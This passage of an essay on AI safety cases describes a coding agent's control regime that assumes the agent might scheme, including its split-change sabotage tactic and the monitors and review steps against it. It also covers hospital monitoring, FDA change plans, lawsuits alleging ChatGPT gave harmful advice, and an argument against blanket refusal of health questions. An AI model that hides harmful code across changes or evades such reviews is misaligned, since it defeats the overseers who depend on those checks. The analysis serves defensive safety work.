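DeepMind's case didn't fit RobotCorp's use. Its claim covered internal deployment, where DeepMind could make assumptions about the quality of its own oversight, but RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. The harm threshold was also far too high. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case had taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. An accident like Knight Capital's, which cost $460 million, wouldn't count against DeepMind's claim but would be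 46 times RobotCorp's limit. Several objections to DeepMind's argument also remained unresolved, but even a sound argument would have had the other two problems.

The team made more progress by changing the scope of the case. It limited use of the agent to product developers and excluded the safety team, because an agent that helps build the safety tools could weaken them. It also expanded the system boundary beyond the agent to include the process for reviewing and releasing code and the physical protections on the robots, so the argument no longer had to rely on the model alone.

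Before the agent's code could enter a product, it would have to pass several controls:

- Software blocks any change that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement or work order.
- Several checking tools with different blind spots examine the code in an environment the agent can't alter.
- Another tool looks at all of the agent's changes together, in case it has split something harmful into pieces that look innocent separately.
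- Two people review any change that affects safety. Neither is the engineer who gave the agent the task, and they first read the code without the agent's explanation.
- If someone confirms that the agent is scheming, the company suspends it and withdraws everything it has contributed since the last verified version.

If bad code still reached a robot, physical limits that software can't override would restrict what the robot could do.

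These controls replaced DeepMind's assumption that oversight which works on people also works on AI. The team dropped that assumption because nobody could measure it. The new argument requires the controls to catch a target share of planted harmful changes without raising so many false alarms that developers can't work. It assumes an adversary who codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process.

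The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Half of the allowed risk is for harm that involves human malice, a quarter is for mistakes, and a quarter (1 in 40,000) is for scheming.

The three-month claim covers updates to the agent only if each update suspends the agent's right to merge code into the product until it passes the tests again. This applies to any change in the model version, the software around it or its permissions. Until the agent passes, it can only propose changes. This is stricter than an expiry date alone, because a new model could arrive in the second week.

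The harm can come much later than three months, so the claim counts harm over the lifetime of the robots. Suspending the agent does not stop code already running in a customer's factory. If RobotCorp discovered scheming, it would therefore have to audit every product containing the agent's code, and recall products if the audit failed.

Finally, the team narrowed the head of product development's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the controls and gathering evidence. RobotCorp can make this decision with much weaker evidence because it can stop the work at any time without having put anyone at risk. The hospital could similarly ask its board to approve a trial in shadow mode before asking it to approve use on patients.

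The trial was a paper exercise in which nobody built the controls, so it can't show whether they work. The case lists the evidence for them as still to be gathered. Barrett and colleagues note that there is no established practice for detecting harm split across many changes, so nobody knows what detection rate to expect. They left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that they didn't write, and they didn't explain where 1 in 10,000 came from. The arithmetic is also unfinished, because the draft allows the full 1 in 40,000 for scheming that works through product code and leaves nothing for an agent that attacks the company's own systems. The team also didn't compare the cost of the controls with the productivity the agent would bring, a comparison RobotCorp would need before paying for them.

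The exercise is more convincing as evidence of how much work falls on the customer. Even after twelve weeks, the team had only the outline of a case. Barrett and colleagues would like developers to publish component cases showing that a model can't cause harm, regardless of oversight, but they doubt that such arguments will remain possible for the most capable models. They know of no component case arguing instead that a model is safe because its aims are good. Customers therefore have to design their own controls, and many small firms that build on these models won't have a safety team to do it.

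### Keeping use within the purpose statement

Once the hospital's system is in use, access limits are the simplest way to keep it to the uses the hospital tested. The software can show the drafting button only on adult medical and surgical wards and take the patient's age from the record instead of asking the doctor.

Some exclusions require a filter that classifies requests and can get them wrong. Suppose the system receives 20,000 permitted requests a year and 100 excluded ones, which are for maternity patients staying on a surgical ward because their own ward is full. A filter that catches 95% of the excluded requests lets 5 through. If it also blocks 1% of the permitted ones, it turns away 200. Doctors whose requests are often blocked may find ways round the filter, such as deleting the word "pregnant" before they ask for a draft. The hospital therefore has to measure both kinds of error.

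A general chatbot's filter has even less information about the user. Someone who asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous may be a nurse, a novelist or a person at risk of suicide, and the chatbot has no patient record to check.

Logs can show how people really use a system. For each letter, the hospital can record the model version, the notes the doctor opened, the draft, the signed letter and the time between the draft and the signature. The logs will contain medical information, so they need access limits of their own. But the figures can be ambiguous. If doctors correct fewer drafts every month, either the drafts are getting better or the doctors are reading less carefully. Another test with planted errors would help show which.

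For the ministry's chatbot, the main thing to watch is the mix of requests. In the earlier example, a rise in legal questions from 1% to 3% of requests doubled the failure rate. The assessor could have someone sort a random sample of 1,000 requests by topic every week and raise an alarm if 20 or more are legal questions. If the true share stays at 1%, there will be a false alarm about once in 300 weeks. If it rises to 3%, the alarm will go off in about 98% of weeks. The ministry should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, it could send legal questions to its lawyers until someone has tested the chatbot on more of them.

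A change in the rate of rare errors is much harder to notice. Suppose doctors recheck 50 random drafts a week, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They have an 87% chance of finding at least one such error within four weeks. In those four weeks, the system will have produced about 1,500 drafts, 15 of them with serious errors. If doctors catch three in four of these, about 4 will have reached patients. If the rate only doubles, to 2 in 1,000, four weeks of checks will hardly distinguish it from the old rate. Sampling after release is therefore good for catching a serious breakdown, but it can't replace testing an update before anyone uses it.

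A safety case can include the time it takes to react. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model's safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below a threshold. It allows the developer one month to notice a growing risk and reduce it before it crosses the threshold. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer expects to need. The hospital could work out its own figure from the calculation above, and check more drafts if four weeks seems too long.

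### Changes approved in advance

The hospital may not control when its model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often update models that others' products depend on, sometimes without notice, so a product's owner can't assume the configuration it validated will stay fixed. The hospital can ask for a fixed version and a notice period in its contract, but the supplier will eventually withdraw the old version.

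Retesting each new version from scratch would mean checking 2,995 drafts, which takes about 500 hours. If a new version arrived every two months, the hospital would need 3,000 hours of doctors' time a year, or nearly two full-time doctors.

A manufacturer applying to sell a medical device in the US can also submit a plan for future changes it can foresee. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the device also has to remain safe and effective. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

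The plan has three parts, which the FDA had already set out at length in a version from December 2024:

1. **A description of the changes.** The list should be short and specific. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, or to accept images from another make of scanner.
2. **A protocol for making them.** It covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and tell users about it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand.
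3. **An assessment of their impact.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A company with permission to sell a device that detects one disease can't use its plan to make the device detect another. If the company releases a retrained model that misses its pass mark, it has departed from the plan, will probably need a new application, and may be breaking the law. The FDA also recommends that the labelling tell users about the plan and the changes made under it, so a hospital can learn that the device it bought last year now works differently.

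Few manufacturers have used the scheme. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), and 72% of the plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for. The researchers called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and couldn't identify its cause.

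The scheme would probably be hard to use for a product built on someone else's general model. "Switch to whatever the developer releases next" isn't a specific change, since a new model may differ from the old one in every respect. A manufacturer could still decide in advance which tests any new version must pass.

The hospital can use this idea whether or not the law treats its system as a medical device. Its plan might allow a new version of the same model, but not a new kind of document, which would need its own purpose statement. When a new version arrives, the system drafts letters for the same 2,995 past stays, and software flags every dose, allergy and follow-up appointment that differs from the old drafts. Doctors had found no serious errors in the old drafts, so they can concentrate on the differences. They also need to check the rest of the text for new errors, but the review should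 still take much less than 500 hours.

This shortcut becomes less reliable each time the hospital uses it. If the supplier adjusts its instructions after every failure on those stays, the stays become part of the tuning, a problem Oreskes and colleagues warned about in 1994. The hospital should add some recent stays to each test, but 300 new drafts without a serious error would show only that the error rate is below about 1%. The plan should therefore require a full annual retest as well, and let the hospital return to the old version if the new one fails.

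### Health questions to general chatbots

The hospital can at least compare how people use the system with the uses it wrote down. That is harder for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything, as health advice shows.

Suppose a provider's terms say that the chatbot's answers are no substitute for a doctor's advice. Engineers would call this an assumption of use, because the provider expects the user to consult a doctor before acting. When a chip maker states such a condition, an engineering firm has to show that it holds. With the chatbot, only the user could check, and they may be asking it because they can't get a doctor's appointment. The disclaimer may affect who is legally responsible, but it doesn't make the answer safer to follow.

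On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. The states also say OpenAI could have foreseen the risks, and that it misled the public into thinking ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Florida had already sued in June.

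OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into the product and would keep adding safeguards. It also said that "no system can be perfect" and offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These statements are mostly about young users and don't directly answer the allegation about medical advice, which also concerns adults.

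The allegations are unproven, and some of the dispute is about which version of the product they describe. In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. Evidence about the old version can support a claim for past harm, but it can't settle whether the current one is adequate.

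The states accuse ChatGPT of preying on vulnerable people, so tests adequate for judging that accusation would have to involve such users, in the kind of long conversations they actually have. A lawsuit can describe terrible conversations without showing how common they are, and OpenAI could report a low rate of bad answers across all users while the rate among people with delusions was high. The hospital applied its error limit separately to patients with interpreters for a similar reason.

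It seems better for a provider to treat health as one of its chatbot's purposes than to have the chatbot refuse every health question. Refusing would stop some bad advice, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling someone with a sudden, severe headache to call an ambulance. Treating health as a purpose means giving it its own definition of success, tests with real users, and stricter handling of emergencies. The provider is in a good position to do this because it can see in its logs which health questions people ask and how often. Once it knows that people ask them every day, it can't reasonably leave health out of the purpose statement just because its terms discourage those questions.
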